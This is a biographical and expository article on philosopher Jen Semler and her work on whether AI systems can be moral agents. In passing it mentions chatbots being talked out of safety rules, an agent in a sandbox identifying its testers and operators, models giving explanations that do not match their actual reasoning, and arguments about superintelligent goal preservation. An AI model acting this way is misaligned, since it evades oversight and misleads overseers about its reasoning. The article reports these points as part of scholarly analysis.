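# Jen Semler: career and work on artificial moral agency

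## Education, posts and early research

Jen Semler is a philosopher who works on artificial moral agency. Her central question is whether an AI system could be a moral agent, meaning an entity that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a centre for practical ethics at the University of Oxford, she is a Lecturer in Philosophy at Birkbeck, University of London, and her research also draws on the philosophy of mind and action. In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argued that AI systems can be moral agents in principle, that existing systems are not, and that people should therefore limit their use of AI in moral decisions.

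### Education and academic posts

Semler took a BA in philosophy and public policy at Duke University, spending one term at Oxford. Byford and Semler (2026) discussed how she went from there to working on AI in *Moral Agents with Jen Semler*, an episode of the Machine Ethics podcast. As an undergraduate she was thinking about moral luck, the puzzle that luck seems to affect how people judge one another when perhaps it should not. For instance, two drivers may be equally careless, but only one of them hits a child. Most people blame that driver far more, though neither driver controlled whether a child was in the road.

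Semler then took an MA in medieval Icelandic studies at the University of Iceland. In an interview for Reuben College's *Reuben Reflections*, she called this an unusual path: she lived in Iceland for a year and wrote a thesis on free will in medieval Iceland. On the podcast she said that the sequence makes more sense looking back than it did at the time, but she sees agency and responsibility as the common theme, since her Icelandic work dealt with fate and free will in the literature of the period. She went on to an MPhil in philosophy at the University of Cambridge. In the acknowledgements of the thesis, she credits Ali Boyle and Alex McLaughlin with helping her turn from a student into a researcher there.

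She then joined the first cohort of students at Reuben College, a new Oxford college, for a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD), which the college funded with an Oxford-Reuben Graduate Scholarship. An early podcast interview, The Philosopher's Nest's *Jen Semler on AI, Icelandic Studies, Women in Philosophy, and Publishing*, introduced her as a graduate student working on the moral status of AI and on population ethics, the branch of ethics that deals with choices about who will exist and how many. By Semler's account, she changed her thesis topic during her first meeting with her supervisor, Carissa Véliz. In the thesis, she rejects Véliz's view that a machine without sentience cannot be a moral agent. Alison Hills, an Oxford moral philosopher, became her second supervisor a year earlier than planned. OpenAI released ChatGPT partway through the doctorate, and Semler told her college that this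 made the project much easier to talk about. The thesis is dated 13 January 2025.

MINT Lab's *Jen Semler* lists three research groups that Semler belonged to as a doctoral student: the MINT Lab (Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory) at the Australian National University, the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, and the Oxford BioXPhi Lab, which works in experimental philosophy. Oxford Continuing Education's *Tutor information* also lists her as tutor on a course about the moral issues that robots, cyborgs and AI systems raise.

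In August 2025 Semler moved to New York as a postdoctoral fellow in the Digital Life Initiative at Cornell Tech, which Helen Nissenbaum runs. Cornell Tech is Cornell University's campus on Roosevelt Island, and Semler was attracted by the fact that almost everyone there works in computer science, information science or engineering. She told Byford that philosophers who work on AI ethics should be willing to engage with people on the technical side, and that in her experience both sides are willing, though each has trouble explaining its problems to the other. Her current post is the lectureship at Birkbeck, which PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, also lists. Neither profile gives a start date, but the podcast episode still introduced her as a Cornell Tech postdoc when it came out in February 2026.

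*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Semler co-wrote, is somewhat separate from her work on moral agency. It concerns the instrumental convergence thesis, which people who fear a superintelligent AI often rely on. The thesis holds that we can predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing its ultimate goals, because certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any end. Keeping its present goals is supposed to be one of these, since a goal the agent abandons may never be achieved. The paper denies this. It argues that failing to take the means to a goal is irrational only for an agent that has the goal, so an agent that gives up a goal does not fail in this way. A defender of the thesis could reply that the agent still had the goal a moment earlier and had reason to protect it then, and the argument depends largely on whether that reply works.

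### "Ought" implies "can"

Semler's first publications, both from 2019, concern the principle that "ought" implies "can", which holds that if a person ought to do something, that person is able to do it. For example, a bystander who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to someone who is drowning, though the bystander may well have a duty to shout for help. Many philosophers accept the principle, which is usually credited to Kant. It is important in moral philosophy because anyone who accepts it can refute a supposed obligation by showing that the person could not have met it.

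Philosophers have often treated the principle as a conceptual truth that follows from the meaning of "ought", roughly as "unmarried" follows from "bachelor". Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) spelled out what this reading predicts about ordinary speakers: competent speakers who understand that someone cannot do something will deny that the person ought to do it. That judgement would be consistent with the principle, but saying that the person ought to do it anyway would count against a conceptual link.

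Vladimir Chituc and colleagues published a test of this kind in the journal *Cognition* in 2016. The study was not Semler's, but Chituc later became one of her co-authors. Participants read about a man who could not keep a promise, either through his own fault or through no fault of his own. Most judged that he still ought to keep it if the inability was his fault, but not otherwise. In a second experiment, judgements about what he ought to do correlated with judgements about how much he was to blame, but not with judgements about what he was able to do. A third experiment found the same pattern for the moral "ought", but not for the "ought" of practical advice, as in what someone ought to do to get what he wants. Mapping Ignorance's *Kant, you can’t* (2016), a blog post on the study, reached the same conclusion about blame, and added that many people had sided with Kant, so the study was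 unlikely to settle the argument.

Semler and Henne (2019), in *Recent experimental work on “ought” implies “can”*, reviewed this literature for *Philosophy Compass*, a journal of survey articles. Paul Henne had been a mentor to Semler, who thanks him in her thesis for showing her that she could do philosophical research. Semler and Henne report evidence against both the conceptual entailment just described and a weaker link, presupposition. Someone who says "she has stopped smoking", for example, presupposes that she used to smoke. They also consider how the evidence affects particular formulations of the principle. In the promise story, the man was able to keep his word until he made it impossible. The experiment therefore counts against a principle requiring that he can keep it now, but not against one requiring only that he could have kept it at some point.

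The evidence is open to dispute. In 2017 Miklós Kürthy, Holly Lawford-Smith and Paulo Sousa objected to a similar set of studies, in which Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri had found that people ascribe obligations to those who cannot fulfil them. They attributed that result to flaws in the studies' design and reported that, with an improved design, participants judged that obligation depends on ability. The objection does not necessarily apply to the promise experiment, which used different materials, but it suggests that answers in this area are sensitive to how the experimenter puts the question. In *“Ought Implies Can” as a Principle of the Moral Faculty* (2019), Kürthy discussed the principle within a theory that models moral psychology on Noam Chomsky's linguistics.

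Cohen (2017), in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, defended the principle differently. He accepted the data and looked for explanations of them on which the principle is both intuitive and true. He discusses, for example, blame validation, the tendency of people who already want to blame someone to adjust their other judgements so that the blame looks deserved. This fits the promise experiment well. Participants who are annoyed with the man for making himself unable to turn up may insist that he "ought" to be there as a way of blaming him. "Ought" and blame would then correlate whether or not the principle is part of the ordinary concept, so the correlation alone cannot show which is the case.

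Surveys would not refute the principle if there were a good independent argument for it. Bart Streumer had offered three arguments that there can be a reason for a person to do something only if the person can do it. If what a person ought to do depends on reasons, the principle about "ought" seems to follow. Streumer's "argument from crazy reasons" is roughly that if people could have reasons to do what they cannot do, they would have reasons to do fantastic things, such as travelling back in time to prevent a war, and it is crazy to think that they do. Another argument is that tables and chairs, which cannot do anything, have no reasons to act, and this would be hard to explain if ability did not matter.

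In *Against Some Recent Arguments for ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’* (2019), Henne, Semler, Chituc, Felipe De Brigard and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong replied that Streumer's arguments fail to support the principle. They credited Streumer with arguing for the principle where others simply assume it, and Streumer answered their objections in the same journal, *Philosophia*. Their conclusion is limited even if it is correct, since a principle can be true when the arguments for it are bad. Together with the review, though, the reply gives philosophers who use "ought" implies "can" as an undefended premise some reason to defend it.

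### Experiments on the ordinary concept of moral agency

Semler continued to do experimental philosophy at Oxford, now on the topic of her doctorate. According to Oxford BioXPhi Lab's *Jen Semler*, she worked in the lab on the folk concept of moral agency (what people without philosophical training take a moral agent to be) and on ordinary intuitions about artificial intelligence. She collaborated with Joanna Demaree-Cotton. Her thesis does not include these experiments, but she writes in it that the work and related conversations influenced how she thinks about moral agency and AI. Her publication list on PhilPeople includes no paper from the collaboration.

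Perhaps unsurprisingly, Semler's thesis does not rely on surveys of people's intuitions. Semler holds that intuitions may reasonably fail when people meet something as unfamiliar as an AI system, and that this is where a theory of moral agency is needed. Surveys can establish what people believe about such systems but not whether those beliefs are correct, much as with the question of whether "ought" implies "can".

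### Three distinctions behind the later work

Philosophers distinguish moral agents from moral patients, which matter morally for their own sake and so can be wronged. Someone who kicks a pet dog for fun wrongs it, so the dog is a moral patient. If the dog bites a visitor, it does harm and its owner may be at fault, but few people would say the dog acted immorally, because it cannot weigh moral reasons or answer for what it does. Most adult humans are both agents and patients, while objects such as toasters are neither.

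Nobody seems to meet a moral agent in daily life that is not also a moral patient. Semler notes that the common view in the literature is that no such agent could exist, but she does not assume this. The claim that moral agency requires moral status would need an argument, and she sees no immediately obvious reason to rule out an entity that can do wrong but cannot be wronged. On the podcast, she said that she takes consciousness to be what makes something a moral patient, though she allowed that there may be other routes to that status. If she is right, an unconscious machine might be a moral agent even if it does not matter for its own sake.

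A moral agent must be an agent, and Semler uses the distinction between action and mere behaviour to explain what that requires. A driver who brakes to avoid hitting a child who has stepped off the kerb is performing an action. If a cramp jerks the driver's leg onto the brake instead, the car slows just as sharply, but the movement is mere behaviour. Semler adopts the standard theory of action, on which an event is an intentional action when it has the right kind of causal connection to certain mental states, such as the driver's belief that there is a child in the road and desire not to hurt her. An observer might be unable to tell the two cases apart, so evidence about a system's outputs does not by itself settle whether the system acts.

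The remaining distinction is between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience: a mental state is phenomenally conscious if, in the phrase Thomas Nagel made famous, there is something it is like to be in it. Access consciousness, the philosopher Ned Block's term, is the availability of a state's content for reasoning, memory and other mental work, whether or not anything is felt. Someone who wakes to the smell of coffee normally has both. They experience the smell, and they can use the information that somebody has made coffee to infer that a housemate is up, or recall it an hour later. The two occur together so regularly in humans that it takes some effort to imagine having the information without the feeling. Semler takes access consciousness to be straightforwardly necessary for moral agency, and her argument concerns only phenomenal consciousness.

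## The Oxford thesis: what a moral agent is and whether AI qualifies

Semler opens *On Artificial Moral Agency* with a thought experiment about TJ, an extraterrestrial who is apparently stranded on Earth. TJ speaks English and can affect things nearby, but nobody yet knows how TJ works inside. Before TJ can live freely among humans, a group of philosophers has to decide whether TJ is a moral agent. Some people would say yes because of TJ's similarities to humans, and others would say no because of the differences. Semler thinks neither reaction settles much. Suppose TJ behaved exactly as a moral agent would, and scientists then found that TJ's brain consisted of gummy worms. To decide whether the discovery mattered, the philosophers would need to know what moral agency requires.

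She organises the thesis around three questions that the case raises: what moral agency is, whether a given entity has it, and why it matters. She answers the third in chapters 6 and 7, which are about handing moral decisions to machines. In the rest of the thesis, she develops an account of moral agency and then considers AI systems in place of TJ.

### Criteria instead of intuitions

Philosophers use "moral agent" loosely. Semler finds at least eight meanings in the literature, including having obligations, being open to praise and blame, and acting competently in moral matters. Some machine ethicists add to the confusion by calling a system an "artificial moral agent" if it merely behaves acceptably in moral settings. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders instead redefine moral agency as interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, so that suitable software qualifies. Semler mostly keeps the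 traditional concept and asks whether a machine could satisfy it.

Semler works out which capacities moral agency requires and then checks whether the candidate has them. The main rival is a relational approach, on which an entity's moral standing depends on how people relate to it. Semler replies with an example about the moral status of pigs. People have started keeping pigs as pets, and many now think that pigs matter more than they used to believe. A relationist may say that the new relationships raised the pigs' status, but Semler argues that people can form these relationships only because pigs are intelligent and can learn, as they always could. Relationships can also mislead, as when a caller warms to a voice on the phone and then discovers that it is automated. Semler adds that communities have often refused moral standing to oppressed groups because they did not regard those groups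 as capable of the right relationships.

Her approach is also broadly functionalist. A capacity matters for what it does, whatever material carries it out, so gummy worms would not disqualify TJ. She also requires that each criterion be testable in principle. She admits that her method would miss any essential ingredient of moral agency that nobody can observe, but answers that no other method would find it either. That is a fair point about detection, but it does not show that no such ingredient exists. She therefore needs a separate argument to answer someone who thinks that subjective experience is essential, and she attempts one in chapter 2.

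Chapter 1 ends by answering two objections to the whole project. The first is that if the capacities are what matter, philosophers could discuss each one separately and drop the label "moral agent". Semler replies that the label marks a role in the moral community, and that several capacities together may justify something that none of them justifies alone. The second objection comes from consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes and may not care what sort of thing produces a good one. Semler asks them to imagine an oracle that has an excellent record of moral decisions but follows no discernible method. Even a strict utilitarian might hesitate to rely on it, because there is little reason to expect the record to continue without some sign that the oracle can identify what is morally relevant. This gives consequentialists a practical reason to care about the capacities, though not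 a reason to value moral agency for itself.

### Two levels of moral agency

In chapter 3 Semler distinguishes what she calls deontic moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from responsible moral agents, who can also deserve blame for those actions. Every responsible agent is a deontic one, since an agent must be able to do wrong to deserve blame for it, but some deontic agents are not responsible.

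Her clearest example, taken from the philosopher Michael McKenna, is Lennie in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*. Lennie, who has a serious cognitive impairment, kills animals and eventually a person without intending to, and he knows to some extent that he has done something wrong. Semler thinks his actions are wrong but that he is not responsible for them. She takes a similar view of children. When a child punches a classmate, adults call the punch wrong, and she denies that this is only a way of teaching the child, since people say the same about imaginary children.

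Deontic agency requires the capacity for intentional action, which rules out hurricanes and ceiling fans, and the possession of moral concepts. A lion acts intentionally when it kills a gazelle, but it has no concept of wrongness, so the killing is not wrong. A toddler who shares his toys only so that others will play with him does not qualify either, because he would stop sharing if that got him more playtime.

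Responsible agency requires two further capacities. Moral reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to notice moral considerations, treat them as reasons and change one's decision accordingly. Moral understanding is a grasp of why an act is right or wrong, good enough to explain the reason and apply it to new cases. Semler uses Huckleberry Finn to distinguish the two. Huck believes he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but protects him anyway. Nomy Arpaly, who made the case prominent in this debate, holds that Huck responds to the features that make his act right. Semler can accept that, but she denies that he is praiseworthy, because he does not understand why he is right. Many readers will think Huck deserves some credit, which gives them a reason to doubt that responsibility requires this much understanding.

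She presents the four capacities as necessary for moral agency but does not claim they are sufficient, so a system that had all four might still not be a moral agent.

A critic could object that Lennie is a responsible agent to a low degree. Semler answers that responsibility comes in degrees, but being the kind of thing that can do wrong does not. She also argues from ordinary excuses that there could be an agent who does wrong but is never responsible for it. If someone forces Kanav to steal a colleague's dog, the theft is wrong although Kanav is not responsible for it, and all of an agent's wrongs could be like this theft. The example gives her argument only limited support, since Kanav can normally answer for what he does, and a critic may say that this is why his act is open to moral judgement at all.

 

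The argument then rests on cases like Lennie's, and on whether people mean it literally when they call such acts wrong.

The distinction changes what counts as a responsibility gap. Writers on AI ethics usually use the term for harm that nobody can fittingly be responsible for. Semler counts a gap as genuine only if something has acted wrongly and cannot answer for it. Suppose a bank manager puts a giraffe in charge of security and the giraffe takes the money. Only the manager has done wrong, and the manager is responsible for that wrong, so there is no gap. Suppose instead that an official puts a child in charge of welfare payments and the child distributes them unfairly. The official is to blame for the appointment, but the unfair distribution is a separate wrong for which nobody is accountable.

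It follows that a system that is not an agent cannot create a genuine gap, however much damage it does. If Semler is right that existing AI systems are not agents, they create none. This may be little comfort to people who have been harmed by a machine and want somebody to answer for it, since their complaint is much the same whether the machine did wrong or merely malfunctioned. Semler accepts that there can be good reasons to worry about automated decisions even without a genuine gap.

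### Do AI systems have beliefs and desires?

Chapter 4 concerns large language models and reinforcement learning systems. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Reinforcement learning systems learn by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward over time. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess this way by playing against itself. Computer scientists call many such systems "agents", but Semler uses the word for something that acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions. Using evidence from 2024 and earlier, she argues that AI systems lack these states on two of the leading theories of what such states are, without choosing between theories.

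On interpretivist views, a system has beliefs if ascribing them makes good sense of its behaviour. Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, and contrasted it with explaining a thing by its physics or its design. Semler argues that the explanation has to be useful. If it only had to be possible, volcanoes would have desires, because people can describe them as wanting to erupt. If it had to be indispensable, humans may turn out to have no beliefs, since a complete neuroscience might explain what they do without mentioning any. She argues that ascribing beliefs to current AI systems is not useful enough to meet her standard.

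Her main evidence is that chatbots' behavior is unstable. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can produce very different answers, and users can talk a chatbot out of its safety rules. In a game of twenty questions, Murray Shanahan and colleagues observed, a human player picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot that has to regenerate its final answer may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. Semler also cites Thomas McCoy and colleagues, who tested models on simple ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet. The models did better when the decoded message was a common phrase than when it was an unlikely one. They were also better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. One could expect both results from systems that predict probable text, whereas beliefs about ciphers would not explain them.

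Semler imagines that chess gains a new rule in 2025, after AlphaZero's training has ended. A human player who missed the news would soon learn the rule, but AlphaZero would keep breaking it no matter how many games it lost.

The argument is weakest in its comparison between explanations. A model predicts the next token in everything it writes, so knowing this alone rarely helps anyone predict what it will write. Asking what a chatbot "knows" about French history is a more useful way to predict its answer to a question on the subject. Semler herself warns against dismissing a capacity just because a lower-level description is available. Her evidence shows that the design explains certain errors better, but this may not hold for the rest of the behaviour.

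Newer systems pose a stronger challenge to the argument because they pursue tasks over many steps. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in April 2026 that it had run OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. This behavior is hard to describe usefully without mentioning what the agent was trying to find out and what it had already worked out. Semler could reply that the agent may show quite different apparent goals in a new session. That would still count against the agent having stable beliefs and desires, but less clearly against it having any during the task.

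### Do they represent the world?

On representationalist views, beliefs are internal states that stand for things in the world, whether or not ascribing them helps an observer. Semler first asks whether a system that has learned only from text can have such states. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared this kind of system to a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. The octopus learns the statistics of the islanders' messages well enough to impersonate one of them. But it cannot help the other islander build a weapon from whatever is nearby, because it has never connected words like "stick" with sticks.

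David Chalmers has argued that a thinker without senses could still think about the world through language. Semler replies that this concerns a being that can already think, while the question is whether language models can think. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière offer a more specific defence. They argue that further training that rewards true answers holds a model to a standard outside language. Semler doubts this too, because the standard comes from data people produced, which may not match the truth.

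She then asks whether the models reason as one would expect if they had ordinary beliefs. Some evidence suggests that they do. In one study, experimenters varied an odd object's structure and the purpose it was made for, and GPT-4 resembled people in how it judged whether the object counted as a mop. Another study found that a model trained on the board game Othello seemed to keep an internal record of the board. Semler objects that the mop study covered only three kinds of object, and that most positive findings have a negative counterpart. For example, models that learned "A is B" often failed to infer "B is A", and models' written reasoning sometimes left out what had influenced their answers.

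She also uses an argument from Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang. If ChatGPT believed that the best bananas grow in the tropics, its evidence would be facts about how people use the word "banana", and no such fact entails anything about bananas. But entailment is a demanding standard for evidence. A historian's evidence about Julius Caesar consists largely of texts, and it can support a conclusion without entailing it.

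Research since the thesis has strengthened both sides. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how a Claude model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the model formed an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is close to what a representationalist would look for, since the representation stands for something and affects what the model does next. On the other side, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model that predicted the orbits of planets well, but when they adapted it to predict the forces involved, it did not recover Newton's law of gravity. Accurate prediction therefore does not guarantee that a system represents what produces the pattern.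 Together, the studies suggest that models represent some things and not others, which makes the claim that they represent nothing harder to defend than it was in January 2025.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current AI has genuine agency, but for different reasons. Their model of basic agency is a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive. They argue that AI systems pursue objectives set by others, do not direct themselves and have no bodily engagement with an environment. Semler would not count the bacterium as an agent in the relevant sense, because it has no beliefs or desires. Their agreement about current AI is therefore limited. A robot with a body and a drive to maintain itself might satisfy Formosa and colleagues but fail Semler's test,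 while a disembodied system with stable beliefs might do the reverse. Their appeal to objectives set by others is also open to a point Semler makes elsewhere in the thesis, that genes and parents "design" humans too.

Both works allow that future machines might be moral agents. Formosa and colleagues accept that a system without consciousness might achieve a limited form of moral agency by combining explicit ethical principles with learning. Semler thinks that a genuine artificial agent would need to be connected to the world beyond language and to keep learning after its release, and that this may require a new kind of architecture.

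### Moral reasons and moral understanding

In chapter 5 Semler argues that even if existing systems are agents, they don't meet the moral requirements for moral agency. She starts with Patrick Butlin's proposal that some reinforcement learning systems act for reasons in a minimal sense, without beliefs or desires. These "model-based" systems learn the likely results of each available action and choose the one with the highest expected long-term reward. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots. People rank possible answers, and the chatbot learns to produce the kind they rank highly. Semler treats this method as model-based, which is generous to her opponents. Butlin's argument requires a model of what will happen next, but the standard version of the method trains a model of what people prefer instead.

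Even with that concession, she argues, the reasons would not be moral ones. A chatbot declines to write something sexist because people ranked sexist answers low, and it would write them if people had ranked them highly. She compares it to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him, which is a reason to keep quiet but not a moral one.

Semler does not think good scores on moral tests show that AI systems are moral agents. Researchers at Microsoft gave language models a test that psychologists use to measure moral development, and GPT-4 reached the level that the researchers associated with graduate students. Semler points out that the theory behind the test is famous, so the training data probably contained examples of the reasoning that scores well. A model can also list the right considerations without basing its decision on them.

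One might object that children also learn morality from praise and scolding. Semler answers that children go on to reflect critically on moral principles, which systems trained on patterns and human approval do not seem able to do. Much of the chapter depends on this claim. Because the claim concerns what a kind of training can produce, the fact that the training began with approval cannot establish it.

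A responsible agent must also act on the reasons it recognises. Semler thinks the goals a system acquires in training could override its moral reasons, much as a severe addiction can override a person's. Semler is therefore not convinced by writers who expect machines to act on their reasons better than people do because machines face no temptation.

Semler relies on an account of moral understanding by her supervisor, Alison Hills. On this account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words and draw the right conclusion about a similar but different case. Semler argues that language models fail mainly at the last of these, though most of her evidence concerns reasoning in general. Models gave up correct answers when users raised invalid objections. They multiplied small numbers well but failed as the numbers grew longer, apparently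 because they had learned shortcuts. They also struggled to combine facts, for example to name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", which requires first identifying the singer as Stevie Wonder.

Later developments have weakened this part of the case the most. Language models now solve mathematical problems far harder than long multiplication, and the Dallas experiment showed one combining facts in the way that Semler's sources had found unreliable. Skill at mathematics is not moral understanding, but Semler inferred that models reason poorly about morality from the premise that they reason poorly in general, and that premise no longer holds.

 

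Another finding by Lindsey and colleagues supports her case better. They asked the same Claude model how it had added 36 and 59, and its answer described the standard school method of carrying the one. The model had actually estimated the size of the sum along one path while working out the last digit along another. Its explanation of a moral decision could likewise fail to match how it made the decision, so a good explanation is only weak evidence that the model decided for the reasons in the explanation.

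## The 2025 paper: moral agency without consciousness

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a robot could, at least in principle, be a moral agent without being conscious. Many philosophers would say that no machine could be a moral agent, however capable it became, because no machine is conscious. Semler imagines philosophers helping computer scientists to build a robot that is a moral agent, when they can give it all sorts of sophisticated capacities but not consciousness. Semler developed the article from chapter 2 of her thesis, and the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* published it online on 30 June 2025.

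### What the paper claims

Semler argues against the consciousness requirement, the claim that only phenomenally conscious entities can be moral agents. Kenneth Himma, for example, has argued that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. Semler finds that many other writers on artificial moral agency assume the requirement without stating it.

The article is about the capacity for moral agency, not its exercise in a particular act. Philosophers such as Nomy Arpaly and George Sher have argued that people can be responsible for an act without being aware of their reasons for it or of what makes it right or wrong. But people are conscious beings, so someone could accept this and still deny that a wholly unconscious robot could be a moral agent. In the thesis, Semler also argues that an agent does not need consciousness to exercise its agency, but the article officially leaves that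 claim aside.

Some philosophers already accept that corporations are moral agents, although a corporation has no experiences of its own. A defender of the consciousness requirement can say that the corporation's agency still comes from its conscious members, but can't say the same of Semler's robot, which would contain no consciousness.

Moral agents would still need access consciousness. To show how this differs from feeling, Semler uses the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences. If it touches a hot stove, it screams, pulls its hand away and can later warn other people about the stove, but it feels no pain. In the thesis, Semler accepts that zombies would therefore be moral agents.

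A zombie can by definition do whatever a human can do, so the example will persuade only people who already think moral agency consists of such abilities. A critic who thinks it also requires feeling can deny that the zombie is a moral agent. Semler therefore needs to show that each of the four capacities is possible without feeling, and spends most of the article trying to do so.

### Action and moral concepts

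Semler thinks nonconscious action is already familiar, since drivers brake and steer many times without noticing each movement. On the standard theory of action, whether action requires consciousness depends on whether beliefs, desires and intentions have to be felt. In one example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and so takes her passport when she travels to Zurich, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Semler argues that intentions have more to do with planning how to reach a goal than with any feeling.

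Desires are a harder case, because wanting something often feels like something. Semler's counterexample is Thea, who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard but need not feel anything in wanting it. Some theories, however, define desire in terms of pleasure. Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure and the desire must be different things. This doesn't answer every such theory, because a disposition to feel pleasure is also different from the pleasure itself. Galen Strawson, for instance, treats desire as a disposition that involves experience.

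Another gap in the argument is that Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people with some unfelt mental states, which doesn't show that an entity could have only unfelt ones. Semler says in the thesis that once we accept such states, we can imagine an entity that has no other kind. John Searle would have disagreed, since he held that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious. Semler can reply that the leading theories of belief define it by what it represents, what it causes or what behaviour it explains, without reference to experience.

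The second capacity is having moral concepts, such as wrongness. Semler takes having a concept to mean, roughly, being able to use it accurately and appropriately. This can be demanding. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary, and someone with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule from a mere convention. But a person can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched any. Pain is a harder case, but people also have a third-person concept of it, which they use to think about others' pain. A robot with this concept could know that those in pain want the pain to stop and that causing pain is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

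Raffaele Rodogno disagrees, arguing that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without experiencing moral emotions. He compares the concept to "red". A blind person with a device that identifies light frequencies could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But she could not grasp why certain colours go with certain moods, because the connection depends on how the colours look.

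Semler replies that someone can miss some inferences and still have the concept, and that the blind person could learn that blue makes people calm and even study why. She also appeals to Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees red. Semler thinks they take for granted that she already had the concept, but one well-known response is that Mary gains a new concept of red, which only someone who has seen the colour can have. Rodogno could say that full moral agents need a concept of wrongness that likewise depends on experience. He would then have to explain why an agent that knows which acts are wrong, and can reason about them, has no obligation to avoid them.

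### Responding to moral reasons

Semler divides moral reasons-responsiveness into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can go home by path A, which is quick but would injure a bystander, or by path B, which is slower and injures nobody. He has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, and then treat it as a reason against taking path A. These are different abilities, since a person might know that causing pain counts against an act but be bad at recognizing pain in people's faces. If he also has the third ability, regulative control, he can choose path B because of the bystander, and could have chosen path A if nobody had been on it.

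Semler argues that none of this requires feeling. A robot could learn that someone is in pain by being told or by detecting the brain activity that accompanies pain. If it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right and helps the stranger as a result, it has acted for a moral reason.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser have argued that robots cannot replicate moral judgement because nobody can reduce morality to a set of rules. Semler answers that the obstacle would then be how people program machines, not the machines' lack of consciousness. The argument also has less force against systems that learn from examples than against systems that follow programmed rules.

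A more direct objection comes from Semler's supervisor, Véliz, who argues in *Moral zombies* (2021) that an agent can change course in response to a reason only if it can feel moved by that reason. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it is hurting her, and the zombie moves. If it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason.

Semler thinks this mistakes the usual way humans respond to reasons for the only way. People sometimes act on a moral argument that stirs no feeling in them, and sometimes they have to act against a strong feeling. If we found out that a woman had made a series of flexible moral decisions without any feelings influencing them, we would not conclude that she was unresponsive to reasons. That seems right about the woman, but unlike the zombie, she has presumably felt pain at some point.

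### Moral understanding

An agent could respond to moral reasons by following a rulebook that it does not understand. Semler compares this to Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following instructions. She uses all six abilities in Alison Hills's account of moral understanding to describe what such an agent lacks.

Suppose it was wrong for Ben to read his sister's diary because she had a right to keep it private. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation of why it was wrong and can explain it in their own words. They can conclude that Ben acted wrongly from the fact that his sister had this right, and they can pick out the right explanation when told only that he acted wrongly. They can also make both inferences about a similar case, such as an employer who opens a worker's letters. Semler points out that these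 six abilities are all abilities to reason and apply concepts, and she sees no reason why they should require conscious experience.

Elisa Aaltola thinks moral agency takes more than reasoning. She distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what another person is feeling, from affective empathy, which involves sharing the feeling. She relies on an account in which psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, while autistic people have the reverse. Since autistic people are moral agents and psychopaths seem not to be, Aaltola concludes that affective empathy is the kind that matters for moral agency.

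Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may be moral agents who understand morality and behave badly anyway, or they may fail to be moral agents because they also have trouble governing their behaviour rationally. Both possibilities weaken Aaltola's inference, although they don't show that cognitive empathy is enough. Semler concedes that there is no direct evidence that it is, because nobody has met an agent with cognitive empathy and no capacity for feeling.

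Paulina Sliwa has objected to accounts like Hills's, arguing that people can know an act is wrong without being able to explain why. She thinks emotional experience can give a person a fuller grasp of what makes an act wrong. But she also allows that there are several ways to gain moral understanding, and Semler uses this to argue that a robot could gain it without emotional experience. The robot's understanding might be less rich, but it could still be good enough for moral agency.

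### The disagreement with Véliz

Véliz calls beings that act like moral agents but feel nothing "moral zombies". She accepts that they could do good or harm, as a hurricane can do harm, but she thinks the idea of a zombie moral agent is incoherent. To be responsible for hurting someone, an agent must understand what it is to hurt someone, and Véliz thinks this takes some experience of pain. She argues that a machine might have a list of "values" with numerical weights, but if it feels nothing, it doesn't value anything and so cannot act for moral reasons.

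On her account, empathy requires only some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, so a person who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour.

Semler doubts that this small amount of experience gives Mel the understanding Véliz's argument requires. Having been sad does not mean that Mel understands depression, and a depressed person could fairly object if she claimed it did. People who have never been refugees can still understand why it matters morally that someone is a refugee. People also understand why it might be wrong to harm an octopus, though they cannot imagine what it is like to be one.

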